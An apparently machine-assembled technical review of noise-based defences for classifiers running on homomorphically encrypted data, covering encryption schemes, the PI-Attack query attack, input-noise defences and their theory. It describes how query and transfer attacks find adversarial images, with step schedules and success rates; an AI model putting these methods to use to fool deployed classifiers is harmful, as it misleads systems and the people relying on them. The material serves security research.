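# Adding noise to defend models that run on encrypted data: robustness, accuracy and privacy

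## Running a model on encrypted data, and what that hides from the defender

Encrypted inference means running a machine-learning model on data that stay encrypted throughout. A hospital might send an encrypted scan to a company that owns a diagnostic model. The company computes on the ciphertext, the scrambled form of the scan, and returns an encrypted answer that only the hospital can decrypt, so the company never learns what the scan showed or what the diagnosis was. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible because adding or multiplying ciphertexts adds or multiplies the numbers hidden inside them, called plaintexts. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed the idea in the late 1970s, and Craig Gentry found the first scheme for arbitrary computations in 2009. According to *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), the earliest practical demonstration on neural networks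 was Microsoft Research's CryptoNets in 2016.

Encryption protects the hospital's data, but a company that computes on ciphertexts cannot check the images it receives for tampering. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are images that someone has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. One proposed remedy is defence noise, random values that the server deliberately adds to the input, the hidden layers or the scores (the numbers a classifier gives its classes). The server can add these values without decrypting the data. The direct evidence for this remedy comes from a single method, RPNet, which *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced and *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) revised. Most other research on noise defences concerns unencrypted models.

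### One query from start to finish

The client owns the input and the decryption key. The server owns the model and is the defender. *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey by Mann, Weinert and colleagues, defines the goal: the client should get the model's output on its input, the server should learn neither the input nor the output, and the client should learn no more about the model's weights than the output reveals. The survey's running example is recognizing handwritten digits, where the input is a 28 × 28 grayscale image (784 numbers) and the output is ten scores, one for each digit.

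*Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) describes a small two-layer network in which the client first generates a public key for encryption, a secret key for decryption, and two kinds of helper key. Evaluation keys keep ciphertexts manageable after a multiplication. Galois keys let the server shift numbers around inside a ciphertext, which it must do to multiply a matrix by a vector. The server receives the helper keys, while the client keeps the secret key.

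Next the client converts the pixels into the number format of the encryption scheme, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server's weights are not encrypted, so it multiplies the encrypted pixels by those weights, sums the products, applies an activation function (the non-linear step between layers) and passes the still-encrypted result to the next layer. After the last layer, the server sends back ten encrypted scores, which it cannot read. The client decrypts them and takes the highest.

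Classifiers usually finish with softmax, an operation that normalises their scores into probabilities. Softmax is awkward to compute on ciphertexts, so most systems leave it to the client. *SoK* (Podschwadt, Takabi and Hu, 2021), a review of 18 encrypted-learning systems, points out that this gives the client the raw scores, or logits, which make the model easier to attack.

In the exchange above, the client sends one message and receives one reply. Interactive protocols instead go back to the client after every layer and combine homomorphic encryption with other cryptographic tools. Mann and colleagues note that these protocols can be more efficient, but the client has to stay online and learns the number and type of the layers. RPNet and RobPI are both non-interactive.

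### Why the network has to change first

The linear layers of a network compute weighted sums, which need only addition and multiplication, so they can run on ciphertexts unchanged, but activation functions cannot. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. To apply it, the server would have to compare an encrypted number with zero, which takes a lot of computation using only addition and multiplication. The server cannot leave the activation out, because a stack of purely linear layers can only compute a linear function.

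The usual workaround is a polynomial activation, which uses only additions and multiplications. CryptoNets and many later systems square each number. Squaring is fast, but its slope grows without limit, so large values can make the weight updates far too large during training. Podschwadt and colleagues describe a common fix, which is to rescale the values before each activation to keep them near zero.

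These changes reduce accuracy, more so on harder images. Among the systems in that review that report both figures, the relative loss on handwritten digits is at most 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one system dropped from 94.2% to 91.4% and another from 86.76% to 75.99%. The loss comes from adapting the network rather than from encryption. Podschwadt and colleagues observe that an adapted network usually performs the same on ciphertexts as on plaintexts, provided the encryption settings are right. Researchers studying robustness can therefore attack the adapted network without encryption and expect the result to carry over to the encrypted version.

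Newer work fits the polynomial to the task. *AutoPoly-HE* (Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) trains the coefficients together with the weights, tries degrees from 2 to 6 and picks the degree that best balances accuracy and computation. For ResNet-18, a standard network, on CIFAR-10, the method chose 0.2339*x*² + 1.1185*x* − 0.0533, with a test accuracy of 85.93%. The method also clips each input to a learned range before applying the polynomial. Clipping is a comparison, so the complete function is not quite the simple polynomial that encrypted computation requires.

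The other difficulty is that ordinary networks use floating-point numbers, while several encryption schemes accept only integers. Fixed-point encoding converts each number to an integer by multiplying it by a constant and rounding. With a constant of 100, a pixel value of 1.37 becomes 137 and a weight of 0.52 becomes 52. Their product is 7,124, which represents 0.7124 with a constant of 10,000. The activation then squares that result, giving 50,751,376 with a constant of 100 million. After a few layers, the values can exceed the range the scheme can hold, making the output meaningless.

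Designers therefore keep the numbers short from the start, which is called quantisation. Xue and colleagues use 8 bits for handwritten digits, 10 bits for CIFAR-10 and 16 bits for retinal photographs.

### Three encryption schemes

How much of this adaptation a network needs depends on the scheme. BFV computes exactly on integers. It can pack many numbers into one ciphertext and process them all with one operation, but it needs fixed-point encoding and polynomial activations. The RobPI paper gives BFV settings for its digit and CIFAR-10 networks, with room for integers up to about 2⁹³, which indicates how fast the values grow. (Its appendix says that "one can follow" these settings, which leaves it unclear whether the attack experiments themselves ran on ciphertexts. If the adapted network behaves alike in both forms, that should matter little.)

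CKKS also packs many numbers into a ciphertext, and it handles real numbers directly, though with small errors. It still multiplies each value by a constant, but a built-in rescaling operation brings the constant back down after each multiplication, so the growth in the worked example does not accumulate in the same way. Activations still have to be polynomials. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* calls CKKS the most widely adopted choice for encrypted neural networks, citing its parallelism and its comparatively efficient way of refreshing ciphertexts so that computation can continue.

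TFHE instead works on bits or small integers. It can look up any function in a table while it refreshes a ciphertext, so it can compute ReLU exactly. Concrete ML, an open-source framework from the company Zama, uses TFHE to convert trained models without retraining them. TFHE is slow because it cannot pack numbers together and every look-up takes a long time. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* describes TFHE networks as very accurate because their activations are exact, whereas *FHEON* (2025), which presents a competing CKKS framework, reports that they are generally only a few layers deep and do poorly on complex tasks. Both can be true, because exact activations do little to help a network that is too small for its task.

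The evidence on RPNet and RobPI comes only from networks that use BFV-style integers with square activations. A CKKS network with learned polynomials or a TFHE network with real ReLUs could respond differently to added noise.

### Two things called noise

Every ciphertext in these schemes contains a small random error. This ciphertext noise is what makes the encryption secure. Without it, an eavesdropper could recover the plaintext by solving ordinary equations; with it, the eavesdropper faces a problem known as ring learning with errors, which cryptographers believe to be hard. (CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) discusses a new quantum attack on some versions of this problem, one far too costly to threaten the US encryption standards it examines.)

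Ciphertext noise grows with each operation, and once it passes a threshold, decryption can return the wrong number. To stay below the threshold, a server can either refresh the ciphertext by running the decryption procedure homomorphically, which is called bootstrapping and takes a lot of computation, or fix the computation in advance and choose settings large enough to absorb all the noise that will build up. The second approach limits multiplicative depth, the number of multiplications that can follow one another. A polynomial of degree *d* needs a depth of at least log₂ *d*, rounded up, so the square needs a depth of one and a polynomial of degree 6 needs three. Elkhatib and colleagues use this formula to score their candidates, but their evaluation rule multiplies one step at a time, so it uses more depth than the formula gives at the higher degrees.

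The random error that encryption adds does not protect a model against adversarial inputs. Under BFV, correct decryption removes this noise completely, so the client sees exactly the scores that the same integer network would give on plaintext. Under CKKS, a small error remains in the decrypted scores, but the scheme confines it to the least significant digits, and it is normally far smaller than the differences an attacker looks for.

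Defence noise, by contrast, has to survive decryption. The server draws a random value, encodes it in the same fixed-point format as the scores and adds it to the encrypted result. If the scores are scaled by 10,000, a noise value of 0.1 is encoded as the integer 1,000. The noise is now part of the message, so the client decrypts the sum of score and noise and cannot separate them from that one reply. This takes one addition, the least computationally demanding operation available, and uses no multiplicative depth. Adding noise earlier in the network takes equally little computation, but the noise then has to pass through the remaining layers.

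### Routes to an adversarial input

An attacker may want the model to output a specific wrong class (a targeted attack) or any wrong class (an untargeted attack). An attacker who knew the model's weights could directly calculate the most damaging change to each pixel. The client in encrypted inference does not know the weights, which leaves three ways to attack.

A client that receives the scores can change the image slightly, send it again and keep the change if the score of the correct class has dropped. Repeating this many times is a query attack, and both RPNet and RobPI aim to make this kind of attack harder. Encrypted services tend to allow it because picking the highest of ten encrypted scores requires comparisons, which are difficult in BFV and CKKS. A server using either scheme therefore has a strong practical reason to return all ten scores and let the client pick.

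If the server returns only the winning label, an attacking client can still search, but a small step usually leaves the label unchanged, and the client learns something only when a step crosses the boundary between two classes. Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues assume such a label-only service in *Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples*, where they attack a digit classifier built with Concrete ML, though their aim is to copy the model.

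The third route is a transfer attack. The client trains a substitute model on the server's answers or on similar data of its own, computes adversarial images on the substitute, whose weights it knows, and sends them to the real model in the hope that the same alterations work there. Noise that misleads a step-by-step search offers little protection against this attack, because the attacker runs the search on the substitute.

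### Why suspicion falls on the client

Cryptographers distinguish semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive, from malicious parties, which may deviate from it in any way. Most work on encrypted inference assumes that both the client and the server are semi-honest. The MUSE protocol assumes a semi-honest server but allows for a malicious client. Mann and colleagues summarise the reasoning: clients are more numerous, less regulated and less well protected than service providers. Xue and colleagues make the same assumptions for RobPI. They argue that a cloud provider has access controls and a reputation to lose, whereas just one cheating client among thousands would break the assumption that clients are semi-honest.

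"Malicious" is a slightly odd word for this client. Sending an adversarial image doesn't break the protocol, which lets the client encrypt any input. Cryptographic checks that force a client to follow the protocol would therefore not block any adversarial inputs.

It is less clear what the client gains from an attack. The main example in the RobPI paper is a face recognition system, where an ordinary user looks for an altered photograph that the model classifies as an administrator. But only the client can decrypt the answer. A lock that acts on the result would have to get it from the client, and a dishonest client could skip the photograph and report "administrator". The attack makes more sense if something forces the client to decrypt honestly, or if the client uses the encrypted service to develop an image for use elsewhere, such as against an upload filter that runs the same model on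 plaintext. Chaturvedi and colleagues mention malware detectors and filters for objectionable content as systems that people have reason to fool. The usefulness of a noise defence depends on whether a deployment resembles these cases, and neither version of the method addresses this.

### The defences that remain

Chaturvedi and colleagues review published methods for detecting adversarial queries and find that encryption defeats them all for much the same reason. One detector compares the internal features of an incoming image with those of normal images. Another removes small disturbances from the image and measures how much it has changed. A third runs two differently trained models and flags the query if their outputs differ. A server could in principle compute any of these on ciphertexts, but the result would be encrypted under the client's key, so only the client, who is the suspected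 attacker, could read it.

Matching similar queries fails in the same way. A query attack sends long runs of nearly identical images, and on an unencrypted service the defender can store recent queries and flag any that are too similar. Under encryption, even two copies of the same image look unrelated because the client encrypts each with fresh randomness, and the server cannot read any distance it computes between them. Because nobody at the server will see the image, the attacker also does not need to make subtle changes unless a person will see the image later.

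The server could conceivably still feed the encrypted verdict back into the computation and blank out the scores whenever the verdict is "suspicious", without learning that it had done so. That would require the comparisons that BFV and CKKS handle badly, in addition to the computation needed for the detector.

Some defences don't require access to the input. The server still knows which account sends each query and how many it has sent, so it can set a quota. It can also try to return less information, although returning only the label requires those same comparisons. Choices made before the service opened, including how the model was trained, still apply.

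Encrypting clients' queries does not prevent adversarial training, which means adding adversarial images with their correct labels to the training set so that the model learns to classify them properly. This training takes place before any client sends a query, on data the server can normally read. In the abstract of their 2022 RPNet paper, Xue and colleagues are therefore wrong to list it among the defences that encryption prevents, on the grounds that the model owner cannot see the plaintext inputs. Chaturvedi and colleagues state that current frameworks support training only on unencrypted data, and they retrained their own digit classifier on altered images without difficulty. The 2022 claim would hold for a model trained on clients' encrypted data, but such training is rare because it is slow and leaves the finished model encrypted under the data owner's key. Podschwadt and colleagues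 estimate that one such system would need almost 28 days for a single pass through the handwritten-digit training set, even with the images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels.

The 2026 version of the paper compares adding noise to the scores with adversarial training, which also defends rather well. Xue and colleagues trained the model on data in which 10% of the images were adversarial. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack failure rate (the share of attacked images for which the attacker finds no adversarial input within the query limit) was 86.20% with adversarial training and 88.04% with noise. The gap was wider in untargeted attacks, at 49.08% against 56.17%. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images with the defence switched on, was 67.88% with adversarial training and 74.10% with noise. In this experiment, the main advantage of noise is therefore its higher clean accuracy.

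The server can still add defensive noise, because it can draw the random values without knowing what the client sent. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that a semi-honest server may not do this, because it must not tamper with the output at all, and because a server allowed to tamper could use the client's reactions to faulty results to recover the secret key. The first reason seems too strict. If the client and server agree beforehand that the service returns scores plus noise of a stated size, a server that adds the noise is following the protocol. The second reason is stronger, because a client who receives randomised answers has a harder time telling agreed noise from tampering.

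## Finding adversarial inputs through an encrypted service

A query attack on an encrypted service might start from a photograph of a cat. The client adds a faint pattern, sends the altered image and decrypts ten new scores. If the cat score has dropped from 6.20 to 6.05, the client keeps the pattern. If the score has risen, the client subtracts the pattern instead, and tries another pattern if that doesn't lower the score either. The search ends when another class has the highest score or the client runs out of queries. In a targeted attack, the client keeps the changes that raise the score of the class it wants.

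This works because a small change to the input has a roughly proportional effect on the score. If the client adds a pattern *q* with step size *h*, the score moves from *f*(*x*) to about *f*(*x*) + *hg*, where *g* is the slope of the score in the direction of *q*. Subtracting the pattern has the opposite effect, so one of the two usually lowers the score. The client only needs to know which of two scores is lower, not the value of *g*, and defence noise is meant to make that comparison unreliable.

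### One frequency at a time

The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform represents an image of *d* × *d* pixels as a sum of *d*² wave patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient. Low-frequency patterns are broad gradients from one side of the image to the other, and high-frequency patterns look like fine checkerboards. Changing one coefficient and transforming back adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image.

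A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, which makes 3,072 patterns to try. Each takes one or two queries. A client limited to 300 queries can try less than a tenth of the patterns, so the order in which it tries them matters.

SimBA-DCT, a 2019 attack, picks the patterns in random order and always uses the same step size. Square, from 2020, ignores frequencies and changes a randomly placed square of pixels at each step. Researchers had tested both mainly on ordinary networks. PI-Attack, which Xue and colleagues called PNet-Attack in 2022, modifies SimBA-DCT to work from the lowest frequency to the highest, because changes that fool a classifier are much more common among low frequencies. It also starts with larger steps, when it is changing the frequencies that matter most.

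The step size follows half a cosine wave. At query *t* it is

*h* = ε [λ_min + ½(λ_max − λ_min)(1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))],

with ε = 1, λ_min = 0.5, λ_max = 1.5 and *T* = 400. (Both versions of the paper print π outside the cosine, which would start the schedule at 2.57, above its own maximum.) The first step is therefore 1.5. After 100 queries the step is still 1.35, and after 300 it is 0.65.

Nothing in either change depends on encryption. PI-Attack would run just as well against any service that returns scores.

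### What the attacks achieved

Xue and colleagues ran the attacks on undefended networks with three convolution blocks, each containing a square activation, followed by two fully connected layers. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Diabetic Retinopathy, a set of retinal photographs. The attacks succeeded on these shares of the images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | Retinopathy, untargeted | Retinopathy, targeted |
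|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 85.64% | 71.56% | 64.32% | 64.14% |
| SimBA-DCT | 78.28% | 73.98% | 73.28% | 51.49% |
| PI-Attack, without the step schedule | 81.33% | 81.48% | 84.36% | 63.28% |
| PI-Attack, with the step schedule | 94.38% | 94.22% | 89.92% | 76.48% |

In the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, the full PI-Attack used 201.5 queries on average, compared with 302.4 for SimBA-DCT. The low-to-high order accounts for 7.5 points of the gain in success rate, and the step schedule accounts for the other 12.7.

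Some of the schedule's benefit probably comes from taking bigger steps rather than from shrinking them. If the version without a schedule used a step of 1, which seems likely from the settings, the scheduled steps were about 45% larger on average over the first 100 queries. The schedule also changes the images more, as measured by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. In the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, the norm rose from 2.79 to 3.61 with the schedule, compared with 2.86 for SimBA-DCT. But larger changes don't explain all of PI-Attack's advantage over the older attacks. Xue and colleagues report that, at an equal average norm of about 3.0 on CIFAR-10, its success rate was still over 20 percentage points higher.

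The reported query counts are odd. SimBA-DCT averaged 302.4 queries for targeted attacks and 101.6 for untargeted ones, slightly above the stated limits of 300 and 100. An attack that stops when it succeeds, and that succeeds on three images in four, should average well below its limit. The reported averages look more like the limit each attack ran under. In that case, PI-Attack did better with about 200 queries than its rivals did with 300, which is still a good result.

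In the 2026 abstract, Xue and colleagues claim that PI-Attack needs 3 to 8 times fewer queries than existing attacks. In 2022 they claimed at least 2.5 times fewer, with the same table of results. The largest saving over either rival in that table is only a factor of 1.5, and in the other three settings all the attacks used practically the same number of queries. The factor might be larger if it were based on the queries each attack needs to reach a fixed success rate, which the papers plot but do not report as numbers.

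Even a factor of 1.5 in the number of queries matters when each query is slow. Baruch, Drucker and colleagues (2023), in *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption*, ran ResNet-18 on encrypted photographs of 224 × 224 pixels and needed 7.43 minutes per image on a graphics processor. At that speed, 300 queries take about 37 hours and 200 take about 25, though a patient attacker can manage either.

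### Whether encrypted networks are harder to fool

In the 2022 version of their paper, Xue and colleagues reported that SimBA-DCT's targeted success rate was about 80% lower on a network adapted for encryption than on an ordinary one. But in the 2026 version, they wrote that private inference can significantly increase a malicious client's ability to alter predictions.

Neither statement has much support. The 80% gap cannot come from the settings behind the table above. SimBA-DCT succeeds on 73.98% of images there, so its success rate on the ordinary network would have to exceed 100%. The 2026 statement rests on a comparison between PI-Attack and older attacks on the same adapted networks. Xue and colleagues report no test of PI-Attack on an ordinary network, which they would need to show that adaptation helps the attacker. Their results do show that an attack with better-chosen steps succeeds,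 so the older attacks' difficulties were not evidence of real robustness.

Other researchers have tested polynomials and low precision separately, without encryption. Polynomials don't seem to offer protection by themselves. *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant improves polynomial nets* (2022) attacked networks of degree 4 and degree 10 on images of clothing and handwritten characters. Without special training, the networks' accuracy fell substantially under the stronger attacks. Limiting how sharply the output can respond to the input helped, most of all against those attacks. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) adds that most tools for proving robustness rely on the straight-line pieces of ReLU and may not work for other activations. Both papers study networks that multiply features together instead of applying a polynomial activation, so these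 networks are similar to the encrypted kind but not the same.

Quantisation looks more protective at first. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) compared full-precision networks with versions at 1 to 16 bits. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks it tested, uses the model's weights to work out which way to shift each pixel, then shifts them all in one step. Under this attack, a full-precision digit classifier kept 33.7% accuracy, while its 8-bit version kept 67.8%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 11.9% and 29.9%.

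The same study also ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels. It starts from a random image that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Under this attack, accuracy was 0% for the 8-bit digit classifier and 8% for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. The study concludes that quantised networks still offer some resistance, because fooling them takes more distortion. That is true of its CIFAR-10 results, but fooling the 8-bit digit classifier took less distortion than fooling the full-precision one (an ℓ2 norm of 4.27 against 5.51).

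The gap between the two attacks has a known cause, gradient masking. Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who follows the slope gets little guidance. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the resulting robustness as a false sense of security, since attackers can search with queries instead. A query attack doesn't compute slopes, but it can still fail if its steps are too small to reach the next stair. This might partly explain why PI-Attack's larger steps did so well, though Xue and colleagues did not test it.

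Results are less consistent for transfer attacks, which are prepared on a substitute model. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* states that they often work better against quantised networks than against full-precision ones, but *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* reviews experiments in which attacks transferred poorly between bit widths. The outcome may depend on how the attacker alters the input. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that 2-bit and 4-bit networks resist small changes to individual pixels better than 32-bit ones, but that low precision does little against adversarial patches, which are conspicuous blocks of pixels that the attacker places in the image. Patches made on a 32-bit model still worked at 8, 4 and 2 bits, and encryption hides such patches from the server.

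### When ordinary inputs break the polynomial

Networks that run under CKKS can also fail without anyone searching for a wrong answer. The polynomial that replaces an activation function usually approximates it closely only over a fixed interval, and its values grow rapidly outside that interval. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials of degree 119 for digit recognition, built from terms that stay between −1 and 1 inside the interval. At a point 10% beyond the interval's edge, the highest-degree term reaches about 4 × 10²², so the result can be enormous even after multiplication by a tiny coefficient.

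One such value passes into the next layer and pushes other activations out of their intervals, and those do the same in later layers. Eventually a number exceeds what the ciphertext can hold and wraps around, so the client decrypts nonsense. The server can't detect this because the values stay encrypted.

The weak point is how designers choose the intervals. They run sample images through the network and record the smallest and largest value at each layer. Baruch and colleagues, for example, first train the network to keep its values close to zero, then estimate the intervals from a held-out sample. An image outside the sample may still produce values beyond these intervals.

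Kern and colleagues show how quickly this goes wrong. They built a digit classifier with intervals from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and gave it digits from USPS, a similar set in the same format. Without any alteration, 5.18% of the images left the intervals. For CIFAR-10 they used a second collection of similar photographs, none of which caused trouble as they were. They then searched for rotations of up to 17 degrees, combined with faint pixel noise, that would push activations out of range. They found one for 0.10% of images in a smaller network and for 46.70% in a larger one. (The percentages count values that left their intervals. Kern and colleagues checked a subset of the digit images under actual CKKS, and every one of those gave a corrupted result.)

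Their remedy is to prove the intervals instead of sampling them. A verification program starts from the allowed range of pixel values and calculates guaranteed bounds on the inputs to the first activation. The designer fits a polynomial over that interval and works out its largest possible error. The program includes that error when it calculates the bounds for the next layer, and the process repeats through the last layer. This guarantees that no permitted image can cause an overflow.

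Proven intervals are wider than sampled ones, so the polynomials need a higher degree to stay accurate. The larger CIFAR-10 network was 77.28% accurate before conversion. With proven intervals, its accuracy fell to 65.20% at degree 119 but was 75.13% at degree 247, where one encrypted query took 191 seconds instead of 167. The digit classifier lost no accuracy. Kern and colleagues expect the bounds to become too loose for much deeper networks unless they extend the method.

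A certificate of this kind guarantees that the encrypted network behaves like the original, but it does not make either one robust to adversarial inputs. If an attacker can fool the original, the encrypted copy is just as easy to fool. The guarantee also covers only pixel values in the permitted range, while a malicious client can encrypt any number. Gaussian defence noise has no maximum, so if the server adds it before an activation, no finite interval is certain to contain the result. The server would have to cut the noise off at some value and allow for it in the bounds.

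Kern and colleagues treat overflow as an accident that happens to honest users, which seems right because a client who causes one on purpose mostly ruins its own answer. The RPNet and RobPI networks avoid this kind of overflow because they use the square function as the activation instead of approximating another function over an interval, although their integers can still exceed the range that BFV allows.

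### What the attacker gains

The question of who is harmed also applies to adversarial inputs. If only the client can decrypt the result, as in the face-recognition example, it can misreport that result without spending a day on queries to find an adversarial input. *EI-DDLGN* (2026), a design for encrypted inference under TFHE, also lets only the client decrypt the result, and its threat model excludes malicious behaviour.

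Suppose a deployment prevents that, for instance by demanding a cryptographic proof of correct decryption. In the example from Xue and colleagues, the server still can't see the photograph, so an attacker who wants the answer "administrator" could send a picture of the administrator. An adversarial input is worth searching for only if the attacker can freely choose neither the answer nor the picture. Xue and colleagues also mention fraud detection and intrusion detection, but a bank would be very unlikely to give the only decryption key to the person it suspects.

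The attack makes more sense when an honest party holds the key. For example, an insurer might encrypt customers' photographs of damaged cars and send them to a company whose model estimates repair costs. A dishonest customer could open an account with the same company, search for an alteration that makes the model estimate the cost of a write-off for a scratched car, and submit the altered photograph to the insurer. The insurer would decrypt the result correctly and rely on it. The customer could not use a photograph of a different, wrecked car, because the photograph has to show the insured one.

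An attacker could also target an upload filter that runs the same model on plaintext. An image that fools the encrypted service may not fool the filter, since the two versions differ in their activations and numerical precision. Converting the model more accurately removes this obstacle. For one digit classifier, Kern and colleagues proved that no score differs by more than about 0.0003 between the original and its polynomial version, while the scores range from about −19 to 25. Almost any adversarial input for one would therefore fool the other.

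Finally, the client may want the model itself, as in the attack by Chaturvedi and colleagues. Adversarial inputs lie just across the boundary between two classes, so they help the client locate it. The client needs truthful answers, but nobody else has to see them, so it doesn't matter that only the client can decrypt them.

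## Noise added to the input or to hidden layers

A query attack relies on the returned score being for the exact image the attacker sent. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that a server can prevent this with one line of code. Their method, Small Noise Defense, adds an independent random number to every pixel of each incoming image before the model classifies it. An attacker who sends a cat photograph with a faint pattern added receives the score for the photograph, pattern and noise combined. Each query gets fresh noise, so if the cat score drops, the attacker can't tell whether the pattern or the noise lowered it.

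Byun and colleagues developed the idea for unencrypted models. Xue and colleagues later tried input noise on networks built for encryption, where it did much worse.

### Small noise on every pixel

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation ν, added to pixel values between 0 and 1. At ν = 0.01, a typical pixel changes by about two and a half brightness levels out of 255. Byun and colleagues found that this much noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet-20, a small standard network, from 91.34% to 90.57% on CIFAR-10. Doubling ν reduced it to 87.56%. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the accuracy of the larger ResNet-50 fell from 76.13% to 75.47% at ν = 0.01.

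The effect on attackers was far larger. With up to 20,000 queries per ImageNet photograph, SimBA-DCT (the attack that PI-Attack modifies) succeeded on 95.2% of images without the defence and 10.4% with it. The average success rate across six attacks fell from 87.9% to 10.0%. Even ν = 0.001, which barely reduced accuracy, lowered the average to 29.5%.

A small amount of noise can disrupt the attack because each step of the attack is small too. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 per pixel shifted the gap between the top two class probabilities by about 0.04. A shift of that size rarely changes the prediction for an image the model classifies confidently, but it can hide the effect of the one faint pattern the attacker is trying to measure.

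Noise also hinders attackers who see only labels, because most of their queries are close to the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can change the label. At ν = 0.01, noise changed the label of 2.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images but roughly a quarter of the images from label-only attacks.

### What the theorems guarantee

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied the same defence, under the name RND, in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and added a theory of it. The theory centres on ν/*h*, the size of the defence noise relative to the attacker's step.

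Their Theorem 1 covers attacks that estimate a slope. The attacker shifts every pixel by a random amount with standard deviation *h*, divides the change in score by *h*, and uses the result to move the image downhill. After *Q* steps, the theorem gives

average squared slope ≤ *C* (ν/*h* + √2/2) / √*Q*,

where *C* depends on the number of pixels, the total change the attacker may make and how sharply the score can respond to the image. A small slope means that the search has settled. The number of steps that guarantees a given slope therefore grows with (ν/*h* + √2/2)². Noise a tenth the size of the attacker's step raises that number by 30%. Noise equal to the step makes it almost six times as large, and noise twice the step almost fifteen times.

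These multiples describe how many steps are enough for the attacker, who may need far fewer, so they are less reassuring for the defender than they look. The search may also settle at a point that isn't an adversarial input. Qin and colleagues treat the growth as extra work for the attacker, and their experiments mostly support this, but the theorem doesn't prove a minimum number of steps. An attacker can also reduce ν/*h* by taking larger steps.

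Theorem 3 covers step-by-step searches such as Square and SimBA. It concerns the sign-flip probability, the chance that noise makes a helpful step look harmful or the reverse:

sign-flip probability ≤ 2*L*ν√*d* / |change in score|.

Here *d* is the number of pixel values and *L* is the most that the score can change per unit of change in the image. Noise on *d* pixel values has a typical length of ν√*d*, so it moves a score by at most about *L*ν√*d* on average. The factor of 2 is there because the comparison involves two noisy scores. The sign can flip only if the two errors together exceed the true change, which becomes less likely as the true change grows.

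This is an upper bound, so it limits how much the noise can mislead the attacker. It doesn't guarantee the defender any minimum effect, because a sign-flip probability of zero would satisfy it.

The bound is also too loose to be informative at realistic settings. For a CIFAR-10 image at ν = 0.02, ν√*d* is about 1.1. A step of length *s* can change the score by at most *Ls*, so the bound drops below 100% only for steps longer than about 2.2. Qin and colleagues allow a total change of only 1 in their ℓ2-limited tests on CIFAR-10, so the theorem does not rule out any sign-flip probability for those attacks.

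### Training the network to tolerate noise

The defender wants a large ν, but the need for accuracy limits how large it can be. Qin and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network, which means training it further, so that it learns to classify noisy images. They add fresh Gaussian noise to each training image for 50 passes through the data. Combining this fine-tuning with the noise defense, which they call RND-GF, lets them raise ν from 0.02 to 0.05.

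The table gives Qin and colleagues' results for WideResNet-28, a large standard network, on CIFAR-10. The NES and Bandit attacks estimate slopes, while Square and SimBA try one change at a time. Every attacker had up to 10,000 queries, and Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and the amount of averaging in the attacker's favour. The last four columns show attack failure rates.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Square | SimBA | NES | Bandit |
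|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60% | 2% | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| RND, ν = 0.02 | 93.60% | 11.6% | 54.9% | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Fine-tuning, no noise on queries | 91.72% | 6.1% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 11.6% |
| RND-GF, ν = 0.05 | 92.40% | 37.8% | 86.3% | 51.6% | 84.1% |

RND alone lowers accuracy by three points, and Square still succeeds on 88.4% of images. Adding fine-tuning lowers accuracy by another 1.2 points but more than triples the share of images on which Square fails. Some of the benefit comes from the training itself, since the fine-tuned network without noise on the queries does much better against NES than RND does. That network is less accurate on clean images than the same network with noise, presumably because it has learned to expect noisy images.

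The gain was smaller on ImageNet. RND-GF reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 74.90% to 71.15%, and the Square attack still failed on only 14.6% of images.

These results look much worse for the defender than those of Byun and colleagues, who didn't test Square. Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated the protection from small noise because it didn't let attackers choose larger steps. Two later studies also found that Square often succeeds despite input noise. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) added noise at ν = 0.02 to a WideResNet-28 they had trained themselves. The network lost 3.95 points of accuracy, and Square succeeded on 76% of images. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) allowed only 1,000 queries against ResNet-18, and Square still succeeded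 on 80.52% of images at ν = 0.01.

Javeri and colleagues also tried BruSLe, an attack that replaces the values of a few pixels. It succeeded on 82.9% of images with the noise and 79.78% without it. This fits the theory, since replacing a pixel's value changes it far more than noise of 0.01 does.

### Moving the noise into hidden layers

Noise can also be added to the features, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add Gaussian noise to the output of one or more hidden layers on every query. This method doesn't require retraining the network.

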